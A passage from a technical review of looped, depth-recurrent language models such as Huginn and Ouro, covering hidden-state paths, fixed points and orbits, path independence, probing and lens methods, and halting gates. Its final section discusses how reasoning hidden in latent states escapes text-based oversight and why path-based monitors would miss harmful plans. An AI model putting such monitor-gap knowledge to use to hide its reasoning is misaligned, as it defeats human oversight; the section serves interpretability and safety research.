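Training with random depths favours predictions that stay similar throughout an orbit because the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. Suppose that probability alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 from one recurrence to the next. The loss then alternates between 0.11 and 2.30 and averages 1.20. A model that assigns 0.5 at every recurrence has the same average probability but a loss of only 0.69. For a given average probability, a constant prediction has the lowest expected loss, because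 the loss rises more when the probability falls than it drops when the probability rises by the same amount. With a fixed number of recurrences, the alternating model could reach a loss of 0.11 by always ending on a recurrence where the probability is 0.9.

This pressure acts on the prediction rather than the state, so the state can keep moving in any direction that hardly affects the output. It also acts mainly at the depths used in training. Fewer than 0.2% of the recurrence counts drawn in training reach 128, the depth used to approximate the limit when measuring Huginn's paths. If Huginn's states are at rest at that depth, it is mostly because the loop continues to behave as it learned to at smaller depths.

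Geiping and colleagues also tried a core block that receives the number of the current recurrence as an extra input. They report that this interacts badly with path independence and produces models that can't extrapolate to more recurrences.

### What a path means in each design

In a DEQ, the path of the hidden state depends on the solver. Broyden's method and plain looping take different paths but give the same loss if they reach the same fixed point. A circle in a plot of a DEQ's hidden states might therefore reflect only how the solver works.

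In Huginn, the trained block produces every state on the path, and almost any of those states could have been the last one in some training run. Training has therefore shaped the path itself, so it makes sense to ask whether an orbit does anything useful. But training's effect on the path is not enough to show that an orbit is useful, as Kim's small networks showed.

The contrast is weaker for a token whose hidden state settles at a stable fixed point. After enough recurrences, the prediction no longer depends on the path the state took, and a solver that found the same point would give the same prediction. The contrast is also weaker if a DEQ's block has several fixed points, because the solver and its starting state then determine which one becomes the output.

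### Path independence

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022), Anil, Pokle and colleagues studied how much a model's starting state matters. They call a model path independent on an input if it approaches the same limiting behaviour from every starting state. For example, the map (x + 1)/2 is path independent because repeating it leads to 1 from any starting value, while repeating x + 1 gives results that always depend on the starting value.

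The definition of path independence explicitly allows the limiting behaviour to be a limit cycle as well as a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues can therefore consistently call Huginn's orbits path independent, since several random starts led to the same orbit. The property is weaker for orbits than for fixed points, because the starting state can still determine the position along the orbit. Two runs on the same orbit can be at different points after 32 recurrences, whereas the state at a fixed point no longer depends on the start.

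To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues defined the asymptotic alignment score. For two inputs A and B, it works as follows.

1. Run the model on each input from its usual start, often a vector of zeros, and keep the two final states.
2. Run it again on A, starting from the final state for B, and on B, starting from the final state for A.
3. For each input, compute the cosine similarity between the old and new final states, and take the average.

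A score of 1 means that the final state points in the same direction even when the network starts from a state suited to a different input. Anil and colleagues checked the score by searching for the worst possible starting states. From these states, a maze-solving network with a score of 0.32 solved no mazes, down from its usual 87%, while a network with a score of 1.00 still solved every maze.

They mainly asked whether path-independent models do better on problems harder than those in training. They trained networks on mazes of 9 × 9 cells and on running parities of 32-bit strings, then tested them on larger mazes and on strings of other lengths. Networks with high scores were much more accurate when they ran for many iterations, while path-dependent networks got worse when they ran beyond their training depth.

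A third factor could explain this correlation, so Anil and colleagues also retrained 12 parity networks with changes meant to affect path independence. Starting half of the examples from random noise raised both the scores and the accuracy, as did using random numbers of iterations. Penalising agreement between final states from different starts lowered both. Random numbers of iterations may also help in other ways, since they train the network to answer after different numbers of steps, but the opposite effect of the penalty makes a causal link between path independence and accuracy more plausible. Huginn's training uses both random starts and random numbers of iterations.

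One of the maze networks never settled to a fixed point. Its state entered one limit cycle with plain looping, which solved 99.98% of the mazes, and a different one with Broyden's method, which solved 99.97%. Its alignment score was 0.99 even from adversarial starts, which suggests that the cycles were small. If the state moved on a circle and the two runs stopped at unrelated points on it, an average cosine of 0.99 would correspond to a radius of about 10% of the mean state. Blayney and colleagues' classifier would label such a circle a fixed point. An accurate model can therefore keep cycling, though which of the two cycles this network entered made little difference to its accuracy.

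Convergence in training wasn't necessary either. Some networks that ran for only five layers in training were far from converging and performed poorly at that depth, but solved the task perfectly when they ran for much longer.

### Three designs that aim for a fixed point

Several groups returned to equilibrium models in 2026. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* introduced the puzzle solver FPRM, which uses convergence as a stopping signal. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) trains a loop whose stable states are meant to be solutions, and runs it from many starting points. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) presents Attractor Models, which are closest to the original DEQ.

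| | FPRM | Equilibrium Reasoners | Attractor Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the puzzle model | 7 million | 5–7 million | 27 million |
| The loop ends when | the residual or the step size is small enough | it reaches a set depth, or a learned signal stops it | the residual is small enough, or it reaches a limit |
| Gradient | through a short window | through a short window | approximate implicit gradient |
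| Sudoku-Extreme, solved | 94.2% | 93.0% from one start, 99.8% with 128 | 91.4% |
| Mazes, solved | 87.0% (Maze-Hard) | 88.9% from one start, 93.0% with 128 (Maze-Unique) | 93.1% (Maze-Hard) |

Differences of a few points between these columns mean little, because scores for the same model vary between papers. The three groups all compare their models with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a small looped puzzle solver from 2025, but report sudoku scores for it ranging from 72.6% to 84.8%. Park and Rusch list FPRM at 91.5% on sudoku, below the 94.2% in its own paper.

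### FPRM: convergence as a stopping signal

After each iteration, FPRM compares its state z with the block's output f(z). The residual is the largest difference between corresponding numbers, divided by the largest number in f(z). If the residual hasn't reached a new low for several iterations, the program shortens the steps to damp oscillations. It computes the residual from the block's full output rather than the shortened step, so damping alone can't make the residual small.

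However, the loop also stops if the steps become too short, and the state may not be near a fixed point when that happens. The tolerance is also loose, at 0.1 in the comparisons of compute use. If the distance to the fixed point shrinks by 10% per iteration, a residual of 10% means that this distance is still about equal to the length of the state vector. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) also asks whether the states at which FPRM halts are fixed points. A follow-up, *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), keeps the damped solver but places every state on a unit sphere, so the state can't grow without limit.

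The stopping signal adapts to the problem. FPRM ran for longer on sudokus with more empty cells and on longer sequences of permutations. After training on sequences of 32 permutations, it was about 98% accurate on sequences of 128. Nobody has shown that this adaptation carries over to text, since the FPRM experiments used only puzzles and algorithmic tasks.

FPRM can also stop on a wrong answer, as it sometimes did in Park and Rusch's sudoku tests. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* compares the standard model with a version that uses post-norm, a different normalisation. The states of both settled about equally well, with similar median residuals below the tolerance, so comparing residuals would not show that the post-norm version solved fewer sudokus.

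### Equilibrium Reasoners: many starts

Huang, Geng and Kolter first measured how much looping itself contributes. An ordinary network of 42 different blocks solved 2.6% of the test sudokus, although it got 93.8% right in training. Two blocks applied 21 times each, for the same number of block evaluations, solved 32.6%. Lengthening the loop and updating the weights after each segment raised this to 74.7%. Adding two states that update at different rates and a learned stopping signal raised it to 84.8%.

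They then made two changes to training. Each run starts from a random state, and each iteration adds a little noise:

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + 0.95 (f(zₖ, x) − zₖ) + 0.01 εₖ,

where εₖ is drawn from a normal distribution. The random starts are meant to make solutions reachable from more places, and the noise to keep the state from getting stuck early. The changes helped on mazes far more than on sudoku.

| Version | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
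|---|---|---|
| Before the two changes, 16 iterations | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| With random starts | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| With random starts and noise | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| The same, 64 iterations | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| The same, 64 iterations from each of 128 starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

The last row uses 512 times as many iterations as the first three. Geiping and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that noise during the loop didn't help a language model, so whether noise helps may depend on the task.

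With 128 runs, the program must choose an answer without knowing the solution. It can take a majority vote, or pick the run with the smallest average residual over its last three iterations. The second method works only if states with small residuals tend to be correct. In the original TRM, it could do worse than a majority vote, because some runs converged to stable states that decoded to wrong answers. Huang, Geng and Kolter call these states spurious attractors. After training with random starts and noise, choosing by residual worked better than voting.

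They also ran 256 sudokus from 512 random starts. For some puzzles, nearly every start led to the solution. For others, only a few did, or correct and spurious attractors coexisted, and more starts can help in both cases. Some puzzles had no correct attractor, so neither more starts nor more iterations can help.

They also derive a condition under which a small residual does guarantee a correct answer. Suppose that, near a fixed point that decodes correctly, one iteration shrinks distances by at least a factor L below 1. Let γ be the smallest lead of the correct symbol over its rivals at the fixed point, and G the fastest rate at which such a lead can change as the state moves. The answer is then correct if

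residual < (1 − L) γ / G.

The condition assumes that the nearby fixed point is the correct one, but the residual can't establish this, because a state close to a spurious attractor can have an equally small residual.

### Attractor Models: a solver after a transformer

In an Attractor Model, an ordinary transformer, the backbone, first computes an initial output vector y₀ for each token. A smaller block then refines y₀ by solving y* = T(y*, y₀), and y* gives the prediction. To support solving for the fixed point, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad cite Blayney and colleagues' finding that most tokens in looped models converge. They use Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states to reach the fixed point faster than plain looping.

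The design uses the implicit gradient in principle, but the language models replace (I − J)⁻¹ with the identity matrix. In the one-dimensional example, this gives a derivative of 1 instead of 1/(1 − a), the share in the last column of the earlier table. In a test with 60 million parameters, the full calculation lowered perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 and took 4.8 times the memory. The identity matrix was too crude for puzzles, so the puzzle models used an approximation with a few more terms.

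Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that implicit training also discourages unstable loops, because (I − J)⁻¹ becomes very large as the loop stops contracting. The inverse does grow this way when an eigenvalue of J is near 1, but an orbit can appear without that growth. The approximation used for the language models also omits the inverse, so its growth can't be the reason those models are stable.

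The puzzle results are uncertain. The model with 27 million parameters reportedly solved 91.4% of sudoku puzzles, but the FPRM researchers got 71.4% when they tried to reproduce it. A version with 7 million parameters solved 54.3%.

For language, the comparison is with ordinary transformers and with Parcae, trained on the same data. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity on Lambada |
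|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 770M | 13.08 | 22.37 |
| Parcae, 770M | 12.49 | 19.71 |
| Attractor Model, 770M | 12.09 | 15.21 |
| Transformer, 1.3B | 11.95 | 17.26 |

Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. On this test, the Attractor Model beat even the larger transformer, which had trained on twice as many tokens. Training the Attractor Model took 25 to 31% less computation than training Parcae across the sizes tested.

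A direct comparison with a 60-million-parameter DEQ shows how much the proposal matters. The DEQ, which started from zero, needed 14.6 iterations on average and reached a perplexity of 42.18, while the Attractor Model needed 8.4 and reached 34.05. When the proposal set the starting state but was not injected at every iteration, only 12.4% of tokens converged within the limit, compared with 99.7% in the standard design. This is further evidence that input injection helps a loop settle.

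During training, the backbone's proposals moved closer to the fixed point. By the end, one iteration gave the best results at every size, and skipping the solver made them only slightly worse. With no iterations, the 140-million-parameter model did at least as well as Parcae of the same size with eight. Solving for a fixed point in training can therefore improve a language model even if it hardly iterates in use and its hidden states follow almost no path.

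## What the paths reveal about the computation

An Attractor Model can predict well while its state hardly moves, and Huginn gets most GSM8K questions wrong although nearly all of its tokens settle. The shape of a path shows whether and how a state moves, but not what the state represents. To find that out, researchers have to decode the state, or change it and see what happens to the answer.

### Motion that doesn't reach the prediction

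Huginn's coda gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If d is a small displacement of the state and G is the Jacobian of the coda, the logits change by about Gd. Adding the same number c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each term in the softmax is multiplied by exp(c), which cancels. So if the entries of Gd are all equal, the displacement doesn't affect the prediction, to first order. Because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and Huginn's state has only 5,280 numbers, there may be no direction with exactly this property, but moving the state in many directions can still have very little effect on the prediction.

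*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) uses this property of the softmax to study how successive updates change the prediction. It also points out that the recurrence at which a model appears to switch answers can depend on whether we compare the probabilities of written-out answers or of answer letters.

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are plausible, and A's logit is higher by m. The probability of A is then 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Three states move on circles of the same size:

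- On the first circle, m is always 2, so the probability of A stays at 88%.
- On the second, m varies between 1.5 and 2.5. The probability varies between 82% and 92%, but A always wins.
- On the third, m varies between −0.2 and 0.8. The probability varies between 45% and 69%, and the winner changes twice per turn.

A plot of principal components could show the same circle in all three cases. The third circle could be small enough for Blayney and colleagues' classifier to label it a fixed point.

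In a small arithmetic model, the hidden state kept moving long after the answer was available, so the prediction didn't need the extra motion. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes a four-layer loop trained to evaluate expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations. The loop could run up to six times, and the training loss covered the prediction after every recurrence, with more weight on the early ones. When the loop stopped as soon as the most likely answer was probable enough, it ran 1.26 recurrences on average and got 100.0% of the answers right. When the stopping rule instead required the hidden state to stop moving, the loop averaged 5.80 recurrences and got 99.5% right.

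The corresponding test on Huginn would be to decode the next-token prediction at every point of an orbit. If the probabilities rose and fell at the orbit's frequency, the orbit would be affecting the prediction. For the "3" in the omelet question, whose hidden state orbits, one would also have to decode the predictions for the first tokens of the reply. The word after "3" is already in the question, so the model's prediction there doesn't affect the answer. The orbit can affect the answer only through later tokens' attention to the "3".

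No one seems to have published this test. Blayney and colleagues came closest when they tracked three summaries of attention patterns over 128 recurrences on the GSM8K question that produced Huginn's largest orbit. The share of attention heads that direct much of their attention to the first token varied somewhat with the orbit. The other two summaries, which measure how widely attention is spread, stayed about the same. But all three average over the question's tokens, so a large change at one token might hardly show, and none of them measures the prediction.

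### Decoding Huginn's arithmetic

If Huginn solved a problem in steps, we might expect to find the intermediate results in its state before the final one. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for them in problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. They told the model to give only the answer, so that it wouldn't write out any steps, and ran it for 16 recurrences.

The state after every layer was decoded in two ways. The logit lens normalises the state and applies the model's output matrix directly. The coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's two coda layers. Each lens ranks all tokens, and rank 1 is the most likely.

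The two lenses gave very different results for the same hidden states. After the loop's fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". The rank of the model's eventual answer therefore jumped up and down throughout the run.

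These jumps repeat every four layers, as a settled token's states do, and are not an orbit. A lens that works on one layer's state may fail on the next layer's, so Lu and colleagues used one layer per lens when they compared recurrences.

Lu and colleagues then selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should have come first. Instead, both results rose quickly in the rankings during the first recurrences, and the final result was generally ahead. In most examples the two swapped places at around recurrence 6. They suggest this could mean that the model re-evaluates its answer, but they didn't investigate further.

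The test could easily miss steps. It takes only one reading per recurrence, so it can't separate two steps within the same recurrence. The 67 questions are also very easy, and Huginn may have memorized some of the answers. It got only 19% of the full set of 2,000 questions right, so a few of the 67 may be lucky guesses. Lu and colleagues say their results don't rule out hidden reasoning that is too subtle or too spread out for these lenses to detect.

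Their GSM8K results don't depend on a lens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when Huginn had to answer without written reasoning.

| Recurrences | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.11 | 4.47 | 4.78 | 4.93 | 4.70 | 4.93 | 4.62 |

Increasing the recurrences from four to 32 gave 24 more correct answers on 1,319 questions. With written reasoning and 64 recurrences, Huginn got 24.9% right by the stricter scoring rule and 38.1% by the looser one. The large gain from looping that Geiping and colleagues found on this test also came with written reasoning. The recurrences therefore seem to improve Huginn's written steps much more than they replace them.

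### A task with known steps

*Inside the Loop* uses a permutation task in which the prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in random order and the model must follow them for a given number of hops. Each hop has exactly one correct node, so the task provides a correct value for the state halfway through a problem, which ordinary text does not. Training never rewards the model for representing the intermediate nodes.

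The researchers trained a probe for each hop and layer, and counted a node as decodable if the probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a second probe trained on shuffled labels. On an eight-hop walk, a model with four layers and eight iterations made roughly one hop per iteration, while one with eight layers and four iterations made several per iteration. A model with 16 iterations finished its walk by iteration 12 in two of three runs.

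An ordinary transformer with 32 different layers could also learn the task when trained at a lower learning rate, but it solved the task differently. On four-hop walks, no node after the start could be decoded in its first 25 layers. Then all three intermediate nodes and the answer became decodable within about five layers. Depth alone therefore doesn't lead to evenly spaced steps.

In the patching tests, the researchers copied the looped model's state from one walk into another that had the same links but a different starting node. In two of three runs, copying the state after the second iteration or later always produced the first walk's answer, while in the third run this happened only from the sixth iteration on. When they copied states between prompts with different links, the model combined the two walks correctly in only one of five runs, so the state isn't simply a pointer to the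 current node that works with any set of links.

The experiment also shows that a state can hold information that its decoded predictions don't reveal. The researchers applied the model's output layer after every iteration, and it never gave more than 10% probability to nodes that the walk had already passed. Yet a probe could still find each of these nodes in the state for about two more iterations.

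This may partly explain why Lu and colleagues found so little, since they used lenses but no probes. Even in the permutation models, the output layer tracked every hop in only one run per iteration budget, while probes found the hops in most runs. Huginn's training may also contribute. The permutation models run for a fixed number of iterations and receive a vector that marks the current one, so they can pace the walk accordingly. Huginn has neither a fixed number of iterations nor such a vector. The permutation models also receive the question only at the first iteration, so they have to carry their progress in the state, which Huginn can partly avoid.

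### How long a concept stays in the state

Wang and Reid tested how much Huginn's state carries forward by altering the injected text. They read the state with the Jacobian lens, which multiplies it by the average Jacobian from the current layer to a later one and decodes the result into tokens. On a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" was readable by recurrence 2 or 3 and stayed readable for the rest of the run.

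Huginn still depends on the injected text in later recurrences, which suggests that it doesn't just find the answer early and store it. When Wang and Reid removed the injected text completely from recurrence 8 onwards, the median rank of the hidden answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one recurrence, and soon after to about 40,000, no better than chance. When they reduced the injected text to a quarter of its strength for only the last four of 16 recurrences, the model's prediction changed on all eight prompts.

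Cutting the injection gives the model an input unlike anything in training, so it could fail for that reason alone. Replacing the prompt with another normal one is a fairer test. Partway through each run, Wang and Reid switched the prompt to one that differed in a single word. The final answer matched the new prompt in all 30 cases, even when only four recurrences remained. The old answer faded within about two recurrences, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

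For these prompts, then, the first 12 recurrences had no lasting effect on the answer. A computation that built up its result over many recurrences couldn't have switched so late. However, Huginn needs only two or three recurrences to answer such prompts, so the experiment doesn't rule out longer computations on harder problems.

The short memory also constrains explanations of orbits, which require some displacements to survive for dozens of recurrences. Either orbiting tokens behave unlike most others, or their motion, like that of sliders, may lie largely outside the directions associated with words. Measuring how much an orbit's plane overlaps with those directions could test the second explanation.

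Ouro, which has no injection, keeps its answers differently, by ending each recurrence in a decodable state that the next recurrence turns back into an internal form. On a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the state after the first recurrence decoded only to words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy" appeared after the second and remained through the fourth. An easy fact was available after the first recurrence, but the answer to 47 + 38 did not settle until the fourth.

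Wang and Reid replaced one concept in Ouro's state with another and counted how often the answer changed to match. The answer did so in 38% of trials when they made the swap in recurrences 2, 3 and 4, but in only 21% when they made it in recurrence 2 alone. In the failures, the new answer often rose in the rankings before later recurrences restored the old one. Removing a single concept in recurrence 2 changed none of 42 correct answers. Removing ten directions instead of one left only six of them unchanged, so Ouro can rebuild a small part of its state but not a large one.

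The Jacobian lens includes only directions that influence the model's later state on average, a limitation that matters for all of these results. A concept that the model represents but isn't currently using contributes almost nothing to the average Jacobian, so the lens can't distinguish it from an absent concept.

### The order of work within a recurrence

In an ordinary transformer, early layers tend to move information between tokens, middle layers tend to build representations useful for classifying the text, and late layers tend to refine the prediction. Researchers call these stages of inference. Blayney and colleagues asked whether a looped model spreads the stages over its whole run or repeats them in every recurrence.

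They measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. For token i, with attention weights αᵢⱼ on itself and the tokens before it, the mixing score is

−Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ / log i,

averaged over all tokens after the first. It is 0 if a token attends to a single token and 1 if it attends equally to all the tokens available. With four tokens available and the attention split equally between two of them, it is 0.5.

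The scores rose and fell in much the same pattern in every recurrence. For each model, Blayney and colleagues correlated the pattern over the prelude, one recurrence and the coda with the pattern over the full depth of an ordinary model, then averaged the correlations over several recurrences.

| Looped model | Compared with | Layers in the pattern | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 14 | 0.89 |
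| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one recurrence | 18 | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 24 | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | −0.24 |

The highest figure is the least surprising, because the retrofitted model got its layers from Llama. Parcae and Ouro developed their patterns while training with the loop, so they are better evidence that looped models tend to develop these stages. Ouro's correlation was higher in the first recurrence, at 0.64. Huginn's pattern has only eight points, so it can show a lack of resemblance but nothing more.

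Blayney and colleagues attribute Huginn's result to its repeated normalisation, which prevents a few numbers in the state from becoming extremely large. Ordinary transformers seem to need such large numbers to produce the stages. When they disabled the part of the retrofitted Llama that creates these numbers, its pattern also stopped resembling Llama's.

Attention settles when the state does, so a settled model is expected to repeat its attention pattern at each recurrence. The new finding is that this pattern resembles that of a complete ordinary transformer. In Ouro, which doesn't settle, the pattern drifted away from its usual form beyond the four recurrences used in training. The same happened in the small Parcae-style model with ρ fixed at 1, but not in the one with ρ = 0.25. In Huginn's largest orbit, the pattern stayed nearly the same from one recurrence to the next, so an orbit doesn't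 necessarily disturb it.

Mixing scores describe how a layer attends, but not what it computes. Blayney and colleagues also trained probes to answer easy science questions from the state. In Huginn, the probes' accuracy rose substantially over about the first ten recurrences and then levelled off, so the recurrences make the state more informative even without recognisable stages.

### What a halting gate uses

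Some looped models include a halting gate, a small trained component that decides when to stop. Such a gate might be expected to follow the path, but it receives only the current state hₜ. In the version that Popescu and colleagues studied, the gate turns this state into a probability eₜ of stopping now. The probability of stopping at exactly recurrence t is then

qₜ = eₜ (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₜ₋₁),

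and the model stops when the sum of these values reaches a threshold. Two paths that pass through the same state get the same value of eₜ there, whether they are circling, sliding or settling. The gate can learn to recognise states that typically occur late in a run, but it doesn't measure motion.

The gate also affects the path during training, because the values qₜ determine how much the prediction after each recurrence counts towards the loss. Popescu and colleagues compared training with a gate to training with fixed weights on the same arithmetic task. The model trained with fixed weights reached 95% accuracy after an average of 1.38 recurrences, using a simple rule based on the gap between the two highest logits. Models trained with a gate needed 2.80 or 3.58, depending on the type of gate, and never reached 98%.

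The main problem was the states that joint training produced, not the gate's design. The right answer was harder to read from those states early on, and no stopping rule could make up for that. When Popescu and colleagues froze the fixed-weight model and trained a new gate on its states, the gate stopped early with little loss of accuracy. A new gate trained on the frozen states of a jointly trained model did no better than the original.

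In Ouro, however, the change in the hidden state was a fairly good signal for when to stop. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's own gate with the best of several simple stopping rules on six tests at two model sizes. The best rule used the change in the hidden state in eight of the 12 cases and the confidence of the prediction in the other four. It was more accurate than the gate in five cases and used fewer recurrences in seven, but did both in only three. Neither approach is clearly better, because the accuracy differences were at most 1.8 points and come from single runs.

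### Refinement, algorithm or deeper network

There are three common ways to describe what the recurrences do:

- Gradual refinement: each recurrence improves the same answer.
- An iterative algorithm: each recurrence completes one or more steps, and later steps use the results of earlier ones.
- A deeper network: the recurrences act like successive parts of a long stack of layers that merely share their weights.

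Different kinds of computation can produce a path that settles. For example, repeatedly applying the rule x → (x + 2/x)/2 approximates the square root of 2. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, and then hardly changes. A rule that follows links from 3 to 11, from 11 to 6 and from 6 to 2 also reaches a fixed point if 2 is linked to itself. If we stop both after two steps, the first gives 1.4167, which is slightly inaccurate, and the second gives 6, which is a necessary intermediate step but the wrong answer. We can tell the two cases apart by decoding their intermediate states.

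The permutation models fit the description of an algorithm well, at least in most runs. For Huginn on ordinary prompts, there is more evidence for refinement than for an algorithm. Its decoded answers appear early and stay, its states become more informative over about ten recurrences, and Lu and colleagues found no clear order in which intermediate and final results appear. In a five-week student project on arithmetic and logic problems, von Busch (2026) also saw Huginn's decoded answers change from wrong to right over the recurrences. That is consistent with refinement, but also with an algorithm that reaches its answer late.

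A looped model can refine its predictions without becoming more confident in them. Blayney and colleagues decoded predictions from looped models and tracked their entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible. They found no meaningful fall in entropy from one recurrence to the next.

The idea that the loop acts as a deeper network is harder to assess because it is partly true by construction. But Ouro and Parcae go through the stages of inference in every recurrence, whereas we would expect a loop that simply imitated a deeper ordinary network to spread them over the whole run, with mixing in early recurrences and refinement in late ones.

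Wang and Reid found evidence for both views of Ouro in its average Jacobians. When they measured each layer's effect on the final output, Jacobians for the same layer in different recurrences were no more alike than other pairs (0.68 against 0.71). By this measure, a layer's effect on the output depends on when it runs, as in a deep network. But when they measured each layer's effect on the end of its own recurrence, Jacobians for the same layer in different recurrences had a similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.72 for different layers.

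The corresponding figure for Huginn, the 0.9991 mentioned earlier, may reflect only convergence, rather than one program running repeatedly. At a fixed point, the state is the same at every recurrence, so the Jacobian must be the same too, whether or not the recurrences are still doing useful work.

### Paths and oversight

People can read the reasoning a model writes out, though the text may not reflect everything the model computes. Geiping and colleagues designed Huginn to reason in its hidden state instead. Blayney and colleagues warn that moving reasoning out of text makes it harder to interpret and control, and call for more research before anyone deploys such systems at scale. Huginn scores about 5% on GSM8K without written steps, which suggests that it can't yet do much multi-step reasoning in its hidden state, but this is a limit of one model rather than of looping in general.

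Path measurements take little compute, apply to every token, and don't require researchers to choose concepts to look for in advance. They can show that a token's state was still moving when the loop stopped, in which case its prediction may depend on the exact number of recurrences. They could also show that an update to a model has changed how it processes certain prompts, and help researchers decide where to use slower methods such as probes and interventions.

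The paths are much less promising as a way of detecting harmful reasoning. A state can settle as quickly on a harmful plan as on a harmless one, and in puzzle solvers, wrong answers can be as stable as right ones. Orbits and sliders are also rare, so a monitor that looked only for them would find few.

One conversation isn't enough to show that the slow convergence on "really wronged" in the bomb request is a warning sign, especially since harmless phrases can be slow too. A proper test would use many pairs of harmful and harmless requests with similar wording and length. A classifier trained on path features would have to beat one that uses only the text, since it might otherwise just be detecting unusual words. It would also have to beat one that uses only the final state to justify recording the path.

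Methods that read a hidden state's content also have gaps. A probe finds only what its training labels cover, and the Jacobian lens misses idle concepts. Path measurements don't make up for the lens's failure to detect idle concepts, because a state can contain one without changing.
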